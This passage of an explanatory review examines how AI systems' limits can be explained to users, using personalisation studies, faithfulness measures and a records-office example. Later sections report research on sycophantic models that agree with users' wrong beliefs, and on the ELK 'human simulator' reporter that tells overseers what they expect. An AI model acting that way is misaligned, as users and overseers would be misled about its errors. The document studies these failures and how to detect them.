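| Highlighted errors | 38.5 | 70.0% |

With highlights, people replaced nearly everything marked. This gave the most correct answers but the lowest scores, because they paid for many translations they didn't need. Judged by accuracy alone, highlighting would have looked like the best form of help. Highlighting also had an advantage it would lack in everyday use, because the program that found the errors had access to a correct English version.

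The transcript raised the average score from 30.0 to 56.7 for people with intermediate French but lowered it from 71.0 to 54.2 for fluent speakers. Han and colleagues suggest that the fluent speakers read the transcript instead of listening carefully. Each of these subgroups had only four to seven people, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that the same explanation may not help everyone.

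### Personalised and common explanations

If different people need different explanations, fitting an explanation to the person should help. The largest recent effect comes from changing only the order of the sentences. In *Learning from How Users Interpret*, Munduku and Negre (2026) had 122 people write about four everyday offers, such as a mobile-phone plan. A program worked out which kinds of information each person emphasised, then used this profile to order six sentences that explained a new recommendation, such as a concert or an exhibition. Everyone read one explanation in each of four orders, and answered two questions about each after it had disappeared.

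| Order based on | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The reader's own profile | 86.5% |
| Another participant's profile | 66.0% |
| The average of the other participants' profiles | 63.9% |
| A language model's choice, using the reader's profile | 73.0% |

This effect is surprisingly large for moving six sentences around, so other researchers should try to replicate it. The questions tested whether people had understood and remembered a recommendation, not whether they could predict an AI system. Any such study would benefit from the second condition, because it shows whether an explanation works better for the person it was made for. In the records office, this would mean giving the clerk's description to the archivist and the archivist's to the clerk.

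Other studies changed the text. In *ReLay*, a language model wrote new summaries based on the questions each person had asked. People scored 9.83 on average with these and 9.03 with a standard summary written by an expert. Of the 50 participants, 27 did better with the personalised summary and 13 did worse. The personalised summaries also differed in content from the standard one, and asking questions may itself have helped people understand.

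In *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024) adapted explanations in a tutoring program to students who scored low on conscientiousness and on enjoyment of hard thinking. These students used the explanations more, understood the hints better and learned more. The explanations were adapted to the students' personalities, not to the concepts they knew.

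*Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to varying vocabulary. Its assistant for business software used less jargon and more examples with novices, and more jargon with experts. In a timed exam, participants averaged 62.0% on questions where they used the adapted assistant and 58.1% on those where they used the unadapted one. With 13 people in the analysis, that difference means little. Participants also found the adapted answers slightly harder to understand, perhaps because the ones for novices were long and time was short. When four of the novices later compared answers at their own pace, they strongly preferred the adapted ones.

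Li and colleagues also found that novices used more jargon in their questions than experts did, because they copied phrases from the exam. An assistant that inferred a user's vocabulary from her messages could therefore credit her with words she didn't understand. If the clerk pastes "low-contrast region" from an error message, that isn't evidence that she understands it.

Even deliberate adaptation can be hard to notice. *Mind the Prompt* (2026) describes a system that adapts explanations of plans to several types of reader, including experts and laypeople. When participants tried to identify the intended reader, they were right 50% of the time in one case study and 62% in the other.

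None of these experiments compared explaining the same facts in each user's own concepts with explaining them in a common wording, so the benefit of a personal vocabulary remains an assumption. Li and colleagues varied the jargon, but only between levels of expertise. The Zelda and Sokoban studies gave every participant the same list of concepts.

### What the experiments have in common

Several experiments compared an explanation with a weak alternative: a list of keystrokes in the Zelda study, a saliency map in the Sokoban study, and a card that people could only partly use in the traffic-light study. No experiment compared a personalised description with a page of advice from a colleague who knows the reader well, though a records office would more likely be choosing between those two.

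Vafa, Steyvers, Anthis, Mozannar, Han and their colleagues all recruited participants through Prolific, an online marketplace for research studies. This makes large samples affordable, but the participants didn't depend on the system for their own work. A crowdworker would first have to learn differences between forms that an archivist has spent years learning to see, so the experiment would partly measure how well the researchers taught those differences.

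Interviews with professionals suggest that this leaves out a lot. For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about AI systems that might help them make decisions. The interviewees' terms differed so much from those of AI researchers that the team had to write a separate list of definitions before it could analyse the interviews. The interviewees used "the system", for example, to mean the algorithm and everything on the screen, including the "contact us" button.

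The interviewees also distinguished between the AI's output, the user's decision and the outcome. If an AI recommends 30 mg of a drug, a doctor prescribes 50 mg and the patient feels better, it isn't obvious whether the AI succeeded. A researcher would therefore have to find out what a doctor counts as success before asking her to predict it. In most of the experiments above, the researchers decided this for the participants.

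None of the studies retested the same people after updating the AI, so they don't show whether people who learned a rule keep following it once an update has made it false, perhaps more confidently than colleagues who were never taught it.

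## Whether an explanation can suit the user and stay faithful to the model

The clerk would probably accept "it misreads old forms" at once, because it uses her own word and she already distrusts the old shelves, but neither reason makes it true. Whether an explanation can both suit her and be true depends on what it is meant to describe.

### What faithfulness means

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. Researchers often confuse the two. A program trained to imitate people's explanations will produce plausible ones, but nothing makes them reflect the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg think the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, for instance when a judge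 relies on one to decide whether somebody is likely to reoffend.

Nobody can observe a reasoning process directly, so tests of faithfulness rest on assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg find three:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method is therefore unfaithful if it explains two models differently when they always agree.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two nearly identical cases.
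- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently. If a method highlights certain words as important, deleting them should change the answer.

Jacovi and Goldberg leave open whether these assumptions hold. The one about identical predictions looks false, since two programs can give the same sums even if one carries digits and the other looks up the answers in a table.

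They also argue that an explanation is an approximation, so it must differ from the model's reasoning on some inputs, and a strict test will eventually reject every method. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask for a graded measure, under which faithfulness could vary between tasks or kinds of input. One statement about the form reader might be very faithful for typed forms and much less faithful for handwritten ones.

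Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, propose such a measure. Their principle is that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in related cases. They extend the counterfactual simulatability test by having the observer predict the model's answer to a similar case twice, first without its explanation and then with it. If A₀ and A₁ are the observer's accuracy without and with the explanation,

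gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

A gain of 1 means the explanation made every prediction correct, 0 means it didn't help, and a negative gain means it misled the observer.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases, such as two patients whose records differed in one or two features. Five language models acted as observers and predicted the tested models' answers. The models' explanations produced gains of 11 to 37% in these predictions. However, in 5 to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers were wrong after reading the explanation. In one such case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

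Explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer were 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points less useful. A model's explanation of a single answer therefore seems to contain a little self-knowledge. This fits Blandfort and Pawar's suggestion that a model can report on one response more easily than on its error rate across thousands.

### Behaviour or inner workings

An explanation could get a perfect gain and still misdescribe the model's reasoning, because the measure uses only the model's answers. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) defines two kinds of faithfulness. A simplified version of a model is behaviourally faithful if its outputs stay within a chosen tolerance of the original's. Compositional faithfulness requires the explanation of every component to match what that component does, again within a chosen tolerance.

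Evidence that an explanation matches a model's behaviour is not enough to show that it reflects the cause of that behaviour. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) examines robot controllers that write out reasoning before they act. If the written reasoning produced the action, the two must agree, but agreement doesn't prove that it did. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model could pass every behavioural test without returning to the real cause of its answer when it writes the explanation, or could return to that cause and still fail the tests. Concept leakage creates a similar problem, because a score labelled "faded" can predict the output well while carrying information about something else.

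*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) suggests how a model could pass a faithfulness test by accident. If a problem has one natural solution, a competent model will behave as though it used that solution, and a model trained to write human-sounding explanations will describe it. The explanation then matches the behavior even if the model isn't reporting on itself.

A statement of a system's limits must be faithful to how the system behaves. "It misreads faded forms" is true if the system does misread them, whatever happens inside it. Adding "because it can't separate the ink from the paper" makes a claim about the system's inner workings, which needs its own evidence.

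Inner workings also matter for cases that nobody has tested. Suppose all the faded forms in the test came from one ministry, which printed its forms in green. Either the fading or the green could be causing the form reader to fail, and the two explanations lead to different predictions for a faded form printed in black. Evidence from inside the network could help decide between them, though testing a few such forms would be simpler.

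*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that evaluators have to choose and justify what they compare, how they assess each comparison, and how they combine the results. For a behavioural test, the records office would have to decide which forms to test, whether a missing comma counts as a misreading, and whether to report an average or the result for the worst shelf. It seems sensible to test the forms the clerk will send and count the errors that matter in her work.

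Jacovi and Goldberg warn against treating users' success as evidence that an explanation is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflected the model's reasoning.

The office can avoid this problem for a statement of limits by checking whether the statement is true separately from whether the clerk can use it. The clerk can sort forms into old and new, and somebody can compare her piles with the system's errors to see whether the statement is true in her sense of "old". Her predictions of the system's errors on other forms show whether she can use the statement.

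### The argument for a conflict

The case against having both properties takes only a few lines:

1. A user understands only statements made in concepts she has.
2. Her vocabulary sorts situations into cells, and it can't distinguish two situations in the same cell.
3. For some users, the system succeeds on some situations in a cell and fails on others.

So no statement about when the system works can be both exact and in those users' own words. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) discusses a related problem, which it calls the "abstractiveness-faithfulness-trade-off".

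A clerk with a box in front of her now is limited almost entirely to the concepts she already has, but people with more time can learn new ones, with or without a new word for them, as the grandmasters did from AlphaZero's moves. Hewitt and colleagues borrow the idea of proximity from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people can learn with help some things they couldn't yet manage alone. With help, the clerk could easily learn what low contrast means. An instrument could also make that learning unnecessary. If the scanner had a lamp that turned red at low contrast, "it misreads forms that turn the lamp red" would be exact and would use only concepts she already has.

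The claim about cells is true of any fixed list of concepts, but even a short list can produce small cells. With k yes-or-no concepts, a user can describe up to 2ᵏ cells. "Old", "typed" and "torn" give eight. Ten concepts give 1,024, which is more cells than there are forms in a test of 1,000. A description could then put almost every form in its own cell and match all the past results without predicting any new ones. The clerk can also identify forms by where they are kept. "The forms in box 14" is exact and in her own words, but it won't help her with box 15. So in practice, an explanation is limited by how long a rule she can use and how many forms the office can test, as well as by which words she knows.

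Someone has to check whether the system's results vary within a cell. If every old form were faded and every new one crisp, "old" would serve the clerk perfectly. A developer could also remove the variation by improving the system until it read everything on the new shelves. But some variation is random. If the system gives different results on the same scan, a richer vocabulary won't make a yes-or-no statement exact, because the archivist and even the developer face the same uncertainty.

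The argument therefore holds for some users, including the clerk, but only because its conclusion requires exactness. "It reads about half of the old forms correctly" is in her words and can still be true. She loses some precision, and the amount can be calculated.

### What each vocabulary costs

Suppose the office tests the reader on 1,000 forms. The reader gets all 700 high-contrast forms right and misreads all 300 low-contrast ones. The archivist and the clerk then each sort the same forms in their own way.

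| Group | Read correctly | Misread |
|---|---|---|
| Faded | 30 | 290 |
| Crisp | 670 | 10 |
| Old | 190 | 210 |
| New | 510 | 90 |

The best yes-or-no rule in a given vocabulary predicts the more common result in each cell. Its accuracy is

sum of the larger count in each cell / total number of forms

For the archivist, this is (290 + 670) / 1,000, or 96%. For the clerk, it is (210 + 510) / 1,000, or 72%. The rule "it always works" would be right 70% of the time.

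If the clerk's only concepts are "old" and "new", no rewording can get her beyond 72% on these forms. Verma and colleagues' guarantees hold only if the user's predicates can express a correct description, and this formula measures how far a vocabulary falls short of that.

The gain of two percentage points makes the clerk's rule look almost worthless, because accuracy counts every mistake equally. Retyping the old forms would catch 210 of the 300 errors, but it would also mean retyping 190 forms that the system had read correctly. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does.

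She can decide this better from probabilities. "It reads 85% of new forms and 47.5% of old ones correctly" is true of the sample, although it doesn't tell her which old forms will fail. Suppose retyping a form takes one minute and an undetected error wastes m minutes. She should retype the old forms if 0.525 × m is more than 1, which means m is above about 1.9, and the new ones too if m is above about 6.7. Someone compiling a family-history index, where an error wastes one minute, should retype nothing, while an official calculating pensions, where it wastes an hour, should retype everything. A single yes-or-no rule would be wrong for at least one of them.

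The other option is to teach the clerk to spot low contrast. If she misjudges 10% of the low-contrast forms and 10% of the others, she will correctly predict 270 of the 300 misreadings and 630 of the 700 successes, or 90% of the total. If she makes these mistakes equally often on old and new forms, considering a form's age as well won't improve her predictions. She could misjudge 28% of the forms and still do as well as she would with "old" and "new". So even if she makes some mistakes in applying the right concept, she can predict much better than she would by applying the wrong one perfectly.

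### When an explainer learns to please

A developer who adjusts explanations until users like them may end up telling the clerk something false, though these numbers don't make that inevitable.

Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, built explanations from users' own ways of reasoning. They asked ten people how they recognise fake product reviews. The cues people named included whether a review describes a real experience, tells a coherent story and has believable emotions. A language model then used these cues to explain the verdicts of a program that detects fake reviews. When 166 people compared these explanations with highlighted words on a scale from −2 to +2, where positive scores favoured the explanations, the average scores were 1.31 for understandability and 1.22 for trust.

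The researchers did not check whether the detector used any of those cues. People's ratings of satisfaction and understandability also correlated at about 0.99, so participants hardly distinguished an explanation they liked from one they understood. Naveed and colleagues acknowledge the risk and describe a "double bind" between explanations that are faithful but unusable and ones that are usable but possibly unfaithful to the model. They propose judging every explanation on both "model-fit", whether it makes the system's decision checkable, and "world-fit", whether it ties that decision to evidence people can assess.

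Giving people the explanations they like can also make their decisions worse. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025), 60 people directed a simulated self-driving car through a city. An assistant suggested turns and explained them with a sentence, a highlighted picture or a decision tree. About 30% of its suggestions were wrong, and participants had learned to recognise the wrong ones from irrelevant features in the explanation, such as the weather.

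In a study by Silva and colleagues, one version of the assistant chose the explanation format each person seemed to prefer, while another balanced preference against how well the person had done with each format. People accepted more wrong suggestions from the version that followed their preferences (p = 0.02) and took longer routes. They gave it more positive feedback during the task but seemed to think less of it afterwards. The study is fairly weak evidence about vocabulary because it varied only the format and spread its 60 participants over four comparisons.

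An explanation's faithfulness may depend more on what the developer rewards than on whether the explanation is personalised. *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* (2025) optimised explanations to improve a recommender system's predictions. These explanations matched or beat others on tests of faithfulness. A false explanation can please a reader but is less likely to improve a prediction.

Another precaution is to let the style vary and check the content separately. *PONTE* (Vineis, Silvestri and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that learns a user's style preferences and checks each explanation for correct numbers, completeness and the requested style. This should catch a version for the clerk that changes 47.5% to 74.5%. A check on numbers alone would miss one that changes "faded" to "old".

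Recent experiments support the concern that giving a language model information about its user can make it more sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compared kinds of personal context in 14 models and found that a one-paragraph user profile placed just before the question increased inappropriate agreement the most. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that personalised models were more influenced by a user's opinion in debates. In one model, basic demographic details produced this effect, but neutral text unrelated to the user did not.

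The obvious precaution is to give the model the clerk's concepts but not her theories about the system. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites Wang and colleagues' finding that a statement such as "I believe the answer is X" made models agree with wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time on average. Leaving out her opinion should therefore help. But demographic details also had an effect, so the office can't assume that a plain list of her categories is harmless.

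### The direct translator and the human simulator

Training can teach a system to repeat what people believe even if nobody rewards flattery. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains how, using an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, then carries out the plan whose result looks best. Some plans would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera so that everything looked fine. To predict the picture correctly, the system must have some internal representation of the tampering.

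The owner therefore adds a "reporter", a part that reads the system's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train it on simple cases in which they know the answer. At least two quite different reporters would do well:

- The direct translator converts the system's representation of the situation into human concepts and answers from that.
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the plan, and gives that as its answer.

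People judge the training cases correctly, so the two reporters give identical answers and training favours neither. They differ only when the evidence would mislead a person, which is when the owner most needs the truth. If people label some training cases wrongly, training favours the human simulator, which reproduces their mistakes.

The same thing could happen in the records office if a developer trained a reporter on the clerk's opinions about which forms the system will misread. A human simulator would learn to answer "yes" for old forms. It would agree with her every time but be right about only 72% of the 1,000 forms. The office could discover this by comparing the system's output with the paper forms. Christiano and colleagues are concerned with questions for which nobody has such a record to check against.

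They look for a training method by proposing one and then trying to imagine a case in which it fails. The table shows some of their attempts.

| Proposal | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Have a person plan the tampering and label the result. | The reporter simulates a cleverer person, who would notice any trick that a human could invent. |
| Prefer simple reporters. | Translation may be more complicated than simulating a person. |
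| Prefer fast reporters. | Simulating a person may be quick enough in the training cases. |
| Look for inconsistent answers across similar cases. | The reporter learns to keep its answers consistent. |

A direct translator has to connect the system's concepts to people's, so it becomes more complicated as the two diverge. The human simulator, which repeats what its listeners believe, needs only a model of people, and that model stays the same size. A larger vocabulary mismatch could therefore make training that favors simplicity more likely to produce the simulator.

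The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues did this work, later considered rewarding reporters whose answers vary more (*ELK prize results*). A human simulator could get around this by using the system's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible.

All these failures are hypothetical. Christiano and colleagues look for the worst case, so they reject a method if they can find a single plausible story in which it fails. Such a story doesn't show how often real training would go wrong. They also think it plausible that a reporter would most naturally learn direct translation.

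Later experiments provide some support for this more hopeful view. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites work in which simple classifiers recovered correct answers from models' activations even when the models' outputs were wrong. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. They recovered the word both from the model's outputs alone and from its activations. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found the components through which a user's stated opinion biases a model's answer. Disabling them greatly reduced false agreement and left accuracy largely intact, so the model must still have had access to the correct answers.

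The hidden information in these experiments was something people already had a concept for, such as a word or the right answer to a question. The experiments don't test the harder case, in which a translator would have to explain system concepts that have no close human equivalent.

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct, but rewarded it even for accepting wrong answers. Each prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was, and more suggestible evaluators gave larger rewards for false agreement. After training, the researchers described an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, a description the model had never seen. The model then accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. Three of the nine training runs failed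 to produce this improvement. The model also presumably knew how to add already, so the training only had to get it to use that knowledge.

### What finite tests can certify

The records office can check answers against paper only for the forms it tests. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* works out what such tests can establish about the forms it doesn't test, and the results are very different for averages and for rules without exceptions.

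If the tested cases are a random sample, tests can certify an average success rate for each of several groups without any assumption about how the system works. If the m groups have nothing in common, the number of tests must grow in proportion to m / ε², where ε is the error the office will accept. Doubling the number of groups therefore doubles the number of tests, and halving the error quadruples it.

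When groups overlap, one sample can serve several of them. The required number is then at most proportional to

(1 + V) × log(m / δ) / ε²

where δ is the accepted chance that some estimate is off by more than ε, and V measures how badly the best single sample covers the groups. This is good news for personal vocabularies. "Faded" and "old" are different ways of sorting the same forms, so the office can test 1,000 forms once and let each person sort them. If forms are drawn at random from the whole collection, 1 + V is at most one divided by the share of the smallest group. For the four groups in the table, the smallest is "faded" with 32%, so 1 + V is at most about 3.1. Further users add little to the testing unless one of them cares about a very rare kind of form.

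Rules without exceptions are much harder to certify. Suppose n yes-or-no features describe each input, so that there are 2ⁿ possible inputs, and an evaluator wants to know how many of them the system gets wrong, to within M. The theorem states that, for large enough n, no method limited to T tests can do this reliably for every system of moderate complexity if

T × (2M + 1) ≤ 2ⁿ⁻²

The proof compares a system that never fails with one that fails only on a hidden run of 2M + 1 inputs. With n = 20 and M = 100, there are about a million inputs, and the hidden run contains 201. An evaluator who runs 1,304 tests has at most about a 25% chance of testing any input in that run. If every test succeeds, the number of failures could be 0 or 201, and no single estimate is within 100 of both.

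Those 201 failures are only 0.02% of the inputs, so they would hardly change the average. A good sample can therefore support a claim such as "it reads about 98% of crisp forms", but tests alone can't support "it reads every crisp form". For example, the system misread 10 of the archivist's 680 crisp forms, and a sample of 20 could easily have included none of those 10.

The theorem doesn't rule out certification when the evaluator knows something about the system's structure. Suppose the evaluator knows that a system checks whether an odd number of features in some fixed set are true, but not which features are in the set. If the system uses the wrong set, it will be wrong on exactly half of all inputs, so a few random tests will almost certainly reveal the error. Evidence about a system's inner workings might provide knowledge of its structure that tests alone don't, which is another reason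 to care about those workings. The paper recommends that anyone certifying a capability state their assumptions about the tasks. For the clerk, that could be as simple as "tested on forms from the tax and harbour offices, 1950 to 2020".

### Checking a tailored explanation

The office can test a tailored explanation with forms that nobody used in writing it. The clerk predicts the system's results on one batch before reading the explanation and on a similar batch afterwards. New forms matter because a description with enough cells can fit any batch it was based on.

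The measure from Mayne and colleagues also works for people. If everyone starts by expecting success on every form, which is right for 70% of them, the archivist's rule has a gain of (0.96 − 0.70) / 0.30, or 87%. The clerk's gain is 7% with "old" and 67% after the lesson on contrast. Her two words allow at most 72% accuracy, so the 7% isn't a sign that her explanation was badly worded. The office should report that maximum next to her result. Mayne and colleagues report a similar maximum for models that answer inconsistently. Qwen3-32B's explanations had a gain of 35.6%, but even an observer who knew its most likely answer to every question could have reached only 77.8%.

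Another check is to compare two users' versions. If both give probabilities, the probabilities can differ and still be true, but they must imply the same total number of successes. The clerk's figures imply 0.85 × 600 + 0.475 × 400 = 700 successes, so the archivist's must too. If an explainer told the clerk that the system reads 95% of new forms and left the figure for old forms unchanged, the clerk's total would rise to 760 and no longer match the archivist's, which would reveal the error.

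If both versions are yes-or-no rules, the office can find out which is better by running the system on a few of the forms where they disagree. There must be at least 240 of these, because the archivist's rule is wrong on 40 of the 1,000 forms and the clerk's is wrong on 280. Checking these forms would also help expose a human simulator, which would give each person the answer she already believed, so its answers about the same form would conflict. Like a vote among clerks, this check fails when the users share a mistake, so the office should choose people who sort the forms differently.

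Finally, an explainer must be able to tell a user that her words can't express the limit. Sreedharan and colleagues' elimination method can show this for a single failure if it eliminates every concept on her list. For a whole box, her words may be inadequate if her best rule barely improves on "it always works" and the system gives the same result each time it reads the same scan, which rules out chance. The explainer could tell the clerk, "It misreads about half of your old forms, but you can't tell which ones from the words 'old' and 'new.'" It should then show her a few forms the system misreads and a few it reads correctly, so that she can look for the difference.

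Users may dislike this message because it is less satisfying than a simple rule that confirms what they thought. A developer who trains an explainer on users' ratings could therefore train it to stop giving the message. Rewarding the explainer for how accurately users predict the system's errors on new forms would remove that incentive, as long as somebody can find out which forms the system misread.
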